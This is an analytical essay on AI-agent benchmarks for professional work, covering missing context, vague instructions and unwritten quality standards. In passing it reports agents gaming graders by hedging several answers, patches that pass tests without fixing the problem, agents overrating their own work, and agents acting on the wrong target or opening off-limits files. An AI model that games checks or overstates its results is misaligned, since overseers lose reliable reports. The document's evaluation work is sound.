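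The instructions in this version of APEX-Agents are fairly clear. One task asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places and names the valuation model and the annual accounts that contain the necessary figures. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* classes the instructions as self-contained but the surroundings as messier than those of two comparable tests. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent can find and combine information more than whether it notices that something is missing.

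The best of eight models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0% of the tasks. Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, the training-data company behind the test, blamed the failures on scattered context rather than a lack of processing power, according to Geo News (2026). But Vidgen and colleagues did not compare these results with results on the same tasks when someone had already picked out the relevant files. Models often failed on AA-Briefcase even when they needed no extra files, which suggests that Foody's explanation is incomplete.

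### Full marks and partial credit

Both the 3% and the 24% are shares of tasks on which the model met every criterion. Requiring all of them lowers the score, especially when the rubric is long. A model that passes each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, will pass all of them on 66% of tasks with four criteria, but on only 12% of tasks with 20.

APEX-Agents has about four criteria per task. Gemini 3 Flash completed 24.0% of the tasks and met 39.5% of the criteria on average. About 40% of its runs met no criteria, and another 33% met some but not all. Given the 39.5% average, those partly successful runs must have met a little under half of their criteria on average.

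The difference is much larger on AA-Briefcase. The strongest group of models passed about 40 to 55% of rubric items, depending on how many files each item required, but the best model fully completed only 3% of tasks.

Vidgen and colleagues defend the all-criteria score by arguing that every criterion in their rubrics is essential. This is reasonable for a valuation, since a banker cannot use one with the wrong share price. But a consultant might save time with a draft report that meets half the requirements, if she can easily see which half. The all-criteria score is better for judging whether an agent can do a task unsupervised, and the partial score gives a better idea of how much useful material it produces.

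Agents were also inconsistent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 40.0% of the APEX-Agents tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no model solved more than 13.4% of them on all eight. When the same agent both passed and failed a task, its failed runs were about six steps longer on average, so searching for longer didn't guarantee success. Some of those agents were probably repeating unproductive actions.

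### Whether agents look for what is missing

A revised version of APEX-Agents gives more direct evidence about what models notice. Mercor's researchers had found that models sometimes gave several answers to a question that should have had one, such as one valuation based on the median and another based on the mean. The old grader only checked whether the right answer appeared, so hedging could raise a model's score. Some of the original tasks also didn't make clear which answer was correct.

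Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that they chose 240 tasks and added the missing details to emails, spreadsheets and other documents. They told the agents that these details might be there, and they stopped giving credit for hedged answers. An agent now has to find out, as a new employee might, which method the firm normally uses.

Models differed greatly in how often they searched the emails and messages. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so on 93.1% of its runs, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so on only about 15%. Searching seemed to raise the all-criteria score. Bennett and colleagues put the gain, measured at the level of individual tasks, at 29.7% for Kimi K3 and 24.3% for Claude Fable 5.1. The agents chose when to search, and they may have been more careful in general on those runs, which could explain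 part of the gain. Even so, Kimi K3 seems to have been able to use the information but often failed to look for it, despite the hint in its instructions.

Scores have risen quickly. Fable 5.1 led the revised test at 68.6% in September 2026. By late November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2%, Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.1%. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* labels the scores "Pass@1", meaning they count only tasks on which the agent met every criterion in a single attempt. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* gives the best results by job as 95.3% for consulting, 86.9% for banking and 76.7% for law.

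Bennett and colleagues found that clearer tasks raised scores overall, so the rise from 24% to 84% in ten months overstates the progress. Developers may also have trained their models on similar material. Mercor published the original tasks with their answers and sells expert-written tasks for training.

The top score is lower in an independent check, Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, where Alibaba's Qwen4 Max leads with 59.1%. Gemini 3.5 Flash is second, and it is older than the models at the top of Mercor's list, so the newest ones are probably missing. Still, the increase from 68.6% to 84.2% in under three months came after the revision, and it suggests that agents are getting better at this kind of work.

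Results were much less favourable on GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026. According to the business site Under30CEO, it covers eleven fields, sets each task in a simulated workplace, and by default allows eight hours per task. In the finance example, the agent joins a mock deal in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and must find the facts in about 2,000 files. Claude Opus 5.5 was the strongest model overall, and the top score was 12%. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law.

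SemiAnalysis designed GDPx partly in response to what it saw as a weakness of OpenAI's GDPval, whose prompts supply all the details a task requires. The low scores on GDPx can't be attributed only to the difficulty of gathering context, because the tasks are also long and require a lot of expertise. Safety filters also lowered some models' results in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

APEX-Agents also scatters the facts each task needs across a simulated workplace, but the best models complete more than 80% of its tasks. Searching through files therefore can't explain the GDPx results by itself. The amount of material and the length of the work probably matter too, and both are much smaller in APEX-Agents.

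### Memory, search tools and company records

There is good reason to expect that AI systems will soon have access to much of the missing context. Companies can give an agent access to their emails and documents, and an agent with a lasting memory could learn about a project once and use that knowledge on every later task. Employees also need time to acquire context. Kwa and colleagues note that newly hired junior engineers often take weeks to start contributing economic value, and suggest that an AI system able to do month-long tasks might pick up context in the same way.

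Current models are already good at using documents that someone else has selected. Each question in the AA-LCR test comes with documents totalling about 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words), and the model has to combine information from several of them. Fable 5.1 scores 87.5%, according to Mercor. The AA-Briefcase results also fit the optimistic view, since performance fell less for stronger models than for weaker ones as the number of required files grew.

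AA-Briefcase may understate what a system with memory could do. The tasks in a project build on one another over several simulated weeks, but Artificial Analysis runs each one separately, without the model's own earlier work. The model therefore starts each task with no memory of the files, whereas an employee would remember which spreadsheet was out of date and which manager had changed her mind. The published scores don't measure how much this kind of memory would help.

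Some of the failures also look easy to fix. If a model finds the right email when it searches but searches in only 15% of runs, a developer could train it to search more often, or a company could build the search into the software that runs the agent. These fixes would help the stronger models on AA-Briefcase less, because those models often overlooked requirements in the task they had been given.

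Agents can also fail when they have access to the documents. τ³-Banking tests customer-support agents that work with about 700 interconnected policy documents, and the best score on Mercor's list is 59.8%. These agents also have to carry out actions such as resolving disputes, so some of the failures may have causes other than search.

APEX-Agents also supplies every file that its tasks require, and for the revised version the files were checked to make sure they pointed to one correct answer. Ordinary company records may not contain the answer at all. In the sales report example, only the regional teams remember that two territories merged in August. If nobody wrote that down, an agent with access to every file in the company would still have to ask someone.

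## Working from ambiguous or incomplete requirements

When the answer isn't in any file, an agent has to ask for it or guess. This often happens with requirements, because the person who requested the work may be the only one who knows what she wants.

Requirements can be unclear in three ways. Some have more than one reading, as "wrong" does in the message about the sales report. Some are missing, as when the message doesn't tell the analyst whether she may change already-published figures. Others conflict; for example, the sender may want the merged territories shown as one region while the finance director wants last quarter's layout. An agent can sometimes work out which reading is more likely, or find a missing requirement in old records. But if two people want incompatible things, someone with authority has to choose.

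An agent that delivers the wrong thing may have missed a gap in the requirements, or it may have noticed the gap and guessed anyway. The result looks the same, but the second failure is probably easier to fix, because the agent may only need encouragement to ask.

### A payroll task with one rule removed

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies incomplete instructions. One of its tasks gives an agent an attendance file and a list of salary rates, and asks for each employee's total earnings in April. As an invented example, suppose the complete instruction also says that hours beyond 40 a week earn 1.5 times the normal rate, and an employee on $20 an hour works 45 hours in each of four weeks. Her 160 ordinary hours earn $3,200 and her 20 overtime hours earn $600, so the company owes her $3,800.

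Without the sentence about overtime, the agent multiplies 180 hours by $20 and produces a spreadsheet that underpays her by $200. Nothing crashes, and the total looks plausible. Asking whether hours over 40 a week earn a higher rate would have prevented the mistake, though a careful agent would first check whether the list of salary rates already answers the question.

People could disagree about whether the shortened instruction is incomplete. Pu and colleagues give the example of "find all users between 18 and 34", which becomes a different but clear task without the ages. They tried to filter out such cases. Someone who had never run a payroll might see nothing missing from an instruction that omits overtime, whereas a payroll clerk would suspect that overtime matters.

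### Scores before and after removing information

The best way to measure how much unclear requirements hurt performance is to keep the task and its grading fixed and remove information from the instructions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) did this with the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had selected partly because their descriptions were clear. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a vague summary, leaving out details such as code snippets and error messages. Six models then worked from the full issue, from the summary alone, or from the summary with instructions to question a simulated user who had the missing details.

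All six models did worse with only the summary than with the full issues, and asking questions improved their scores significantly, by up to 74%. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full issues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These percentages are higher than the share of the loss that questions recovered. For example, a model that reaches 50% of its full-issue score without asking and 80% with asking has recovered 60% of what it lost.

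The set-up made the task easier in one way, because the models' instructions stated that the user was withholding useful details. The results may also understate how much missing information lowers performance, because some models could have been trained on the real fixes.

Pu and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, on longer tasks from three benchmarks. They deleted one or two details, such as a file name or a threshold, from each instruction, and counted a task as a success if at least one of three attempts met the benchmark's standard. The table shows averages across models.

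| Benchmark | Complete instructions | Information removed | Information removed, questions allowed | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% | 56% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% | 19% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (code repair) | 91% | 73% | 79% | 33% |

The size of these falls depends heavily on how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They ran agents on the shortened versions and deliberately included a large share that the agents had failed every time. These made up half the versions on MCP-Atlas, and Opus 4.5 succeeded on only 14% of them without asking. In another fifth, agents had reliably worked out the missing detail, and Opus 4.5 succeeded on 90% of those. The scores for complete instructions are also inflated, because for two of the benchmarks the researchers kept only tasks that their reference models had already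 solved. The table therefore shows that missing details can greatly reduce success rates, but not by how much on a typical work request.

Although the simulated user knew every deleted detail, asking it questions usually recovered much less than the full loss in performance. GPT-5.2 was an exception on SWE-Bench Pro, where asking questions raised its score from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score with complete instructions. On the office tasks, it asked questions in 87% of its attempts but gained only 6.5 points.

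OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) is a similar test of professional work. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations, and each is based on real work by experienced professionals. On a subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared AI and human results without being told which was which. They judged Claude Opus 4.1's work, the best of any model at the time, to be as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons.

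To test how models handle vaguer requests, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, removing hints about where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened prompts and had particular trouble working out the context. GDPval gives a model one attempt and no chance to ask questions, so this experiment doesn't measure how much a conversation would have helped.

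### Instructions spread over a conversation

People often explain what they want a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as coding, database queries and arithmetic, into small pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one further fact per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours instead of the correct five.

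Across 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction was split across several messages than when it was given complete. GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on code and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. Splitting the instruction lost little information, since models that received all the pieces in one message scored 95% as well as they did with the complete instruction.

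The models didn't have to ask for the missing facts in this experiment, because the user would reveal them anyway. They did badly mainly because they answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then held on to their first answers. Their consistency suffered more than their peak ability. A model's score in its best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled.

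Repeating the facts helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with complete instructions and 59.1% with split ones. When the user restated everything in a final message, it scored 76.6%, recovering about half the loss. Given the same list of facts without the earlier conversation, it scored 90.9%, so its own earlier wrong answers were apparently still lowering its score. A user would do better to start a new conversation and paste in everything at once.

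Developers can train much of this weakness away. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced the problem on school arithmetic, where performance fell by at least 31%, and then trained the models on such conversations. The training recovered 75 to 100% of the loss, and only the smallest model got worse at following complete instructions. Arithmetic problems are far simpler than a long project, but the method also worked in other domains with little extra training.

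### Tests of newer models

Incomplete instructions still caused large drops in AI performance in 2026. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 tasks and wrote six incomplete versions of each, making the goal, the context or a constraint either ambiguous or missing. One task is to count the lines in a file. When the goal is ambiguous, the instruction is to give a suitable summary of the file. When the goal is missing, the instruction names the file but not what to produce. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4, attempted every version of each task.

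Unclear goals lowered the share of tasks completed by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted and nobody replied. When the context was unclear, agents processed about 67,000 more tokens per run, possibly because they were comparing data sources.

When constraints were unclear, agents completed almost as many tasks as before (2.1 points fewer), but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73.0 points. The drop is less alarming than it looks because the graders applied the same rules whether or not the agent had been told about them. A new employee who had never heard that a file was off limits might open it too. Huang and colleagues estimated that if someone had fully answered every question the agents asked, the agents would have completed much of the unfinished work but still broken most of the same rules, presumably because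 an agent seldom asks about a rule it has no reason to suspect.

Huang and colleagues found that missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did. Pu and colleagues saw a different pattern in office tasks. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of instructions with a detail deleted, but on only 19.2% when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced the detail. The two results may be compatible, because an ambiguous instruction that narrows the possibilities makes a guess more likely to be right, while a vague phrase that adds nothing can hide the fact that something is missing.

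The newest models have also had trouble with jobs commissioned by real clients. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and must question a simulated client before it writes any code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote software that passed every test on 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%.

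Li and colleagues also quizzed each agent on what the client wanted, with about five questions per job, and Astra scored 87.5%. If it had an independent 87.5% chance of understanding each of five requirements, it would understand all five on only 51% of jobs. Misunderstandings are therefore common enough to explain all its failures, although some failures were probably due to ordinary programming mistakes. Agents that scored higher on the quiz also delivered more working software (a correlation of 0.89 across nine models), but stronger models may just be better at both.

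### Noticing a gap and asking about it

Vijayvargiya and colleagues came closest to separating failures to notice missing details from decisions to guess at them. They gave each model a random mix of full issues and vague summaries, and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. With a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the vague summaries and asked unnecessary ones on 8% of the full issues. When it was told that its success depended on having all the relevant details, those rates fell to 18% and 3%. It could evidently tell the two kinds of issue apart, so many of its misses under the neutral instruction were probably guesses rather than failures to notice.

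With moderate encouragement to ask questions, Llama 3.1 70B failed to do so on 9% of the incomplete issues, down from 57%. But it also asked questions on 95% of the complete issues, which suggests that it couldn't recognise when information was missing. Qwen 3 Coder didn't ask questions under any of the instructions, so its results don't show whether it noticed missing information.

A good result doesn't prove that a model noticed the ambiguity in its instructions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five cases in which no model pointed out that an instruction contained an ambiguous verb, such as "finalize". Some models avoided harm only because they happened to choose the less risky reading.

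*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests agents on tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information and lets them ask a person questions. Models completed 75 to 89% of tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24% when they had to decide when to ask. Each task contains several gaps, and an agent must resolve all of them to pass, so agents may have noticed many of the gaps and still failed. Rewarding a mid-sized model for well-chosen questions improved its judgement, so this skill seems trainable.

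How often a model asks questions also depends on the set-up. Pu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 79% of its attempts at incomplete office tasks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which drew on the same collection of tasks, found that the model asked questions in only 23% of sessions, and that its first question came, on average, halfway through the work. A rate from one set-up is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will ask in another company's software.

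### Whether people would do better

People also fail when they don't know what someone wants, so a drop in AI systems' scores when instructions are incomplete does not show that they are at a disadvantage relative to people. To show that, researchers would have to give people the same incomplete instructions.

The main experiments didn't compare AI systems with people given the same incomplete requirements. Laban and Hayashi, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Pu and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues compared AI systems only with AI systems. In GDPval, the human results came from professionals whose tasks were based on their own work. Patwardhan and colleagues describe new attempts by GPT-5 at the shortened prompts, but none by people.

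People would also have done badly on some of these tests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues define an underspecified issue as one that lacks information an expert would need to solve it. In *AmbiBench* (2026), AutoGLM, an agent that operates a phone, completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones, but it had no way to ask what the user meant.

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) compared how three models and human participants followed building instructions, some of which left out details. Both were less certain about the incomplete instructions, and both usually chose the reading that fitted the context. When one speaker's instructions repeatedly turned out to mean something other than that reading, some people kept choosing it with less confidence, while others began to vary their choices. The models did something similar. This suggests that people and models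 handle simple gaps in similar ways, but it doesn't show how either would handle a week-long project.

METR also gave people and models the same brief issues in its pull-request experiment. On the issue described in a single sentence, the contractor did slightly better than the models. But only one person attempted it, the models were from 2024, and there was no fuller version of the issue for comparison.

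People's main advantage at work may be that they ask about unclear requirements without being told to, but none of these experiments measured how often employees do this. Employees also guess sometimes, and give colleagues reports that are confident but wrong.

### When a question is worth asking

Asking makes sense when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the loss from interrupting someone. If p is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L is the loss from a wrong result and c is the loss from the interruption, this means asking when pL > c. This assumes that the person knows the answer and the agent will use it correctly.

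Suppose a question takes a manager five minutes, including the interruption. Experts in the GDPval study took an average of 109 minutes to assess a result. If a wrong guess wastes one such review, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above about 5%. But if the agent is choosing a heading colour that takes a minute to change, even a 50% chance of error wastes only half a minute on average, so it should guess and mention its choice.

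Pu and colleagues tested how an agent behaves when it believes that questions are more or less of a burden on the user. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was a busy executive or that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to help. With the executive, it asked 124 questions over 300 attempts, which raised its average progress on the tasks by 16.7 percentage points. With no description of the user, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. With the attentive user, it asked 266 and gained 25.6 points. Going from 124 to 186 questions added 6.6 points, while going from 186 to 266 added only 2.3, less than a third as much per question. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have asked its most useful questions first, so a user who is short of time can discourage questions without losing most of the benefit.

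Asking more questions doesn't always produce better work. In Ambig-SWE, Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, yet they got similar amounts of information. Sonnet 4 usually explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

Asking a question also has a greater downside when one person supervises many agents, because other agents may have to wait for help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this situation mathematically. Each agent can search existing records, continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, or join a queue for the person's attention. A successful search frees the person to help another agent. An agent with plenty of other work may have reason to ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply.

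Guessing is most dangerous when an action is hard to undo. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on 69 kinds of server and software maintenance, varying the clarity of the instruction while keeping the environment and the safe action fixed. When the instruction left the target unclear, agents tended to act on the wrong one. A manager can send back a payroll spreadsheet that contains an error, but clarifying an instruction no longer helps once an agent has deleted the wrong database.

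## Meeting standards that are not written down

An agent can find every fact it needs, understand the request correctly, and still hand in work that nobody can use. For example, an agent might be asked only to correct the regional figures in the third-quarter sales report. It corrects them, but gives them in pounds when the finance director expects thousands of pounds, and doesn't mark which published numbers have changed. It also deletes a column that looked redundant, which causes errors in the budget team's forecast because the forecast reads from that column. Finally, it writes twenty pages of explanation for someone who needed three sentences before two o'clock.

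The sender didn't mention any of this because everyone in the office takes it for granted. As with the missing constraints in *AM-Bench*, an agent is unlikely to ask about these standards. It could look up some of them in a style guide and infer others from last quarter's report. The hardest ones for an outsider are matters of degree, such as how much checking is enough.

An automatic grader usually checks only whether the result works. To measure whether the work also meets unwritten standards, researchers have asked people who know the field whether they would accept it.

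### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 describes an early study of this kind, which used 18 issues from two open-source projects, stdlib (a JavaScript library of about 8 million lines) and Hypothesis (a Python testing tool of about 100,000 lines). The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR's staff read all the issues and judged them clear and free of any need for private knowledge, so missing context and vague requests probably explain little of the result.

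An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' hidden tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues by hand. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but the reviewers found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. The table converts METR's percentages into numbers of attempts.

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
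|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests included with the code | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems with code quality | 7 | 2 |

In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji in half. Its function passed the tests and did the same job as the maintainers' version. But it was longer, checked its inputs unnecessarily, and counted the characters with new code although the library already had a function for that. The agent also didn't write adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

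For the four attempts that passed the tests, the average estimate was 26 minutes. That is about a third of the time the original developers spent on an average issue, so the agent had done a good part of the work. These estimates are rough because METR's staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the human fix, without timing anyone.

Some of the standards were written down, since METR had told the agent to run any style checks the project used and to include the code it used for testing. Three of the four attempts that passed the tests still had formatting, style or type errors, so part of the problem was a failure to follow instructions. The two projects are also unusually strict because each has hundreds of contributors and could not otherwise keep its code consistent. The owner of a small prototype might have merged the emoji function without reviewing it closely.

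### How often maintainers accept AI-written patches

The reviewers in that study did not maintain the two projects, and they knew that an agent had written the code. In March 2026, METR published a larger study that addressed both problems. Its reviewers were four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which are three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches (code changes) for 95 of the benchmark's issues. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers chose whether to accept each patch or request changes, and METR did not tell them who had written it.

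METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%.

Dividing the raw rate by 0.68 gives the exact share of good patches if maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. A raw rate of 0.34 then means that half of a model's patches are good. But if maintainers also accept 10% of bad patches, the share of good patches q satisfies 0.68q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.34, which makes q about 0.41. The adjustment therefore somewhat overstates the share of good patches if maintainers accept some bad ones.

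The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the automatic grader's score after the adjustment, and 34.9 points lower without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the issues, while the maintainers accepted about 23% of their patches, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

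The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the large gap there might be due as much to that reviewer's strictness as to the project's standards.

The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they did not fix the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases in which its patches passed without properly fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, acceptance hardly rose, but many more of the failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where OpenAI's GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. Unwritten standards therefore account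 for only part of the gap, and the rest comes from tests that were too weak to catch faulty code.

Some of METR's choices favoured the models and others worked against them. METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common fault among working attempts in the 2025 study. It also treated every patch that failed the automatic grader as one maintainers would reject. In a small check, maintainers would have accepted such a patch on only one of 27 issues. But OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in about 16% of the benchmark's problems, mostly in the tests, so the true acceptance rate may be somewhat higher.

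The 50% time horizon also depends heavily on who judges success. METR estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the automatic grader judged success, and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. Both estimates are imprecise because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate. The fit also appears to use the maintainers' raw decisions, so some of the drop probably reflects their inconsistency. METR considers it well supported that the automatic grader greatly overstates the horizon, but it has only weak evidence that acceptance is rising more slowly than test scores.

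METR does not claim that the models cannot satisfy maintainers. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after the first review. METR thinks better prompting would probably solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the results is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, and the gap may differ for the much stronger models released since.

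### Clients, families and peer reviewers

Outside software, there is often no test that the work must pass. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each comes with the brief, the input files, and the work a professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

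The freelancers supplied the briefs and files, and the researchers excluded projects that required talking to anyone, so an agent should have all the information it needs. Epoch AI notes that, because the tasks are so self-contained, even high scores would not imply that AI could take over whole digital professions.

When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* listed Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder's news report, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gives 16.1% for Fable 5. Part of the rise may come from a better set-up, since the newer agents had more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project.

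In one project, a client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of her engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. A client would hardly think to specify their shape in the brief. In another project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. The 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures, so the picture didn't show the design it was supposed to.

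Some of these failures have little to do with unwritten standards, because the agents are poor at 3D modelling. Project length doesn't explain them either, since the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer. Agents finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

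Requests to a personal assistant also depend on things that people leave unsaid. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks based on more than 10 million requests from real users. In a typical task, the agent gets a folder of nearly 200 files. An AI judge grades 90 of the tasks with a rubric, and the agent must meet every criterion. More than half of the criteria concern safety, which in this test includes avoiding mistakes such as revealing private information, recommending that someone pay a bill twice or overlooking a family commitment. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of the time.

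Agents met every correctness criterion in 26,151 runs but failed on safety in 2,589 of them (9.9%). In one task, a parent had a work call and a child's school pickup between 3:45 and 4:10 p.m. The agent's plan had to arrange a backup for the pickup in time, and had to keep the parent off the call if nobody else could collect the child. Agents failed this criterion in 422 of 531 runs (79.5%), although few parents would think they had to explain that someone must collect the child.

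An agent failed if it scheduled something during the school pickup or didn't mention the pickup at all. Koc and colleagues found that saying nothing about the issue counted as failure for six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in the tasks they intend to publish, so these results partly measure whether an answer is complete. *ShellBench* therefore doesn't show that agents would have left a child waiting at school in 80% of cases, since the parent might well have remembered the pickup.

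*BARC-Bench* (2026), another test of harmless requests with risky consequences, distinguishes tasks that an agent can complete safely with the evidence it has from tasks that require the user to decide something. The school pickup may involve both, since an agent could presumably learn about it from the files, but the parent might have to decide who should go.

In research, the unwritten standard is how much evidence a claim needs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

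The agents did all the engineering without human help, except with one bug in the software that ran them. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in a model's data, found that they failed, and concluded that no method of that type could work. A reviewer of the other paper called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". That paper had no figures in its main text, while the authors' own had 15.

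Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, even though the agents had instructions about length. Agents don't reliably meet even written standards, as the style checks in METR's first study also showed.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. When they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model had most of the same problems, though it found and used a more realistic dataset.

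### What feedback can fix

Many of the faults in the code would be easy to correct one at a time. For example, a maintainer can ask for missing documentation in a sentence. But every attempt METR's staff reviewed in 2025 had at least three kinds of problem, so a maintainer would have had to request several fixes and check each one.

An AI critic can do some of this. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work, so it added a second agent that opens the files and compares them with the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent keeps revising until the critic accepts the work or the money runs out. This improved the results, although the Center gives no separate figure for the improvement.

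The research agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had plenty of feedback but used it poorly. They sent their drafts to an AI reviewer that never recommended acceptance, and to outside reviewing tools. These reviews included many of the objections the human experts later made, but listed the serious ones alongside many minor ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They put too much weight on the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. They also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

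Feedback is likely to help an agent more with house style than with judging whether its whole approach is good enough. An agent told that documentation is missing knows what to write, but one told that its data are too narrow has to design a better experiment and may have to abandon days of work. The evidence for this difference is limited to a few cases, and newer models may respond to criticism better.

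### When the judges disagree

The four maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. On average, they rated these patches as 90% of the way to being ready to merge, so they disagreed with the original reviewers mostly about the last details. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on, and the projects' standards may have changed since the original decisions.

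Peer review is also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Both figures can be true because the conference rejects most submissions. If each committee accepts 25 out of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, then each rejects about 12 of the papers the other accepts.

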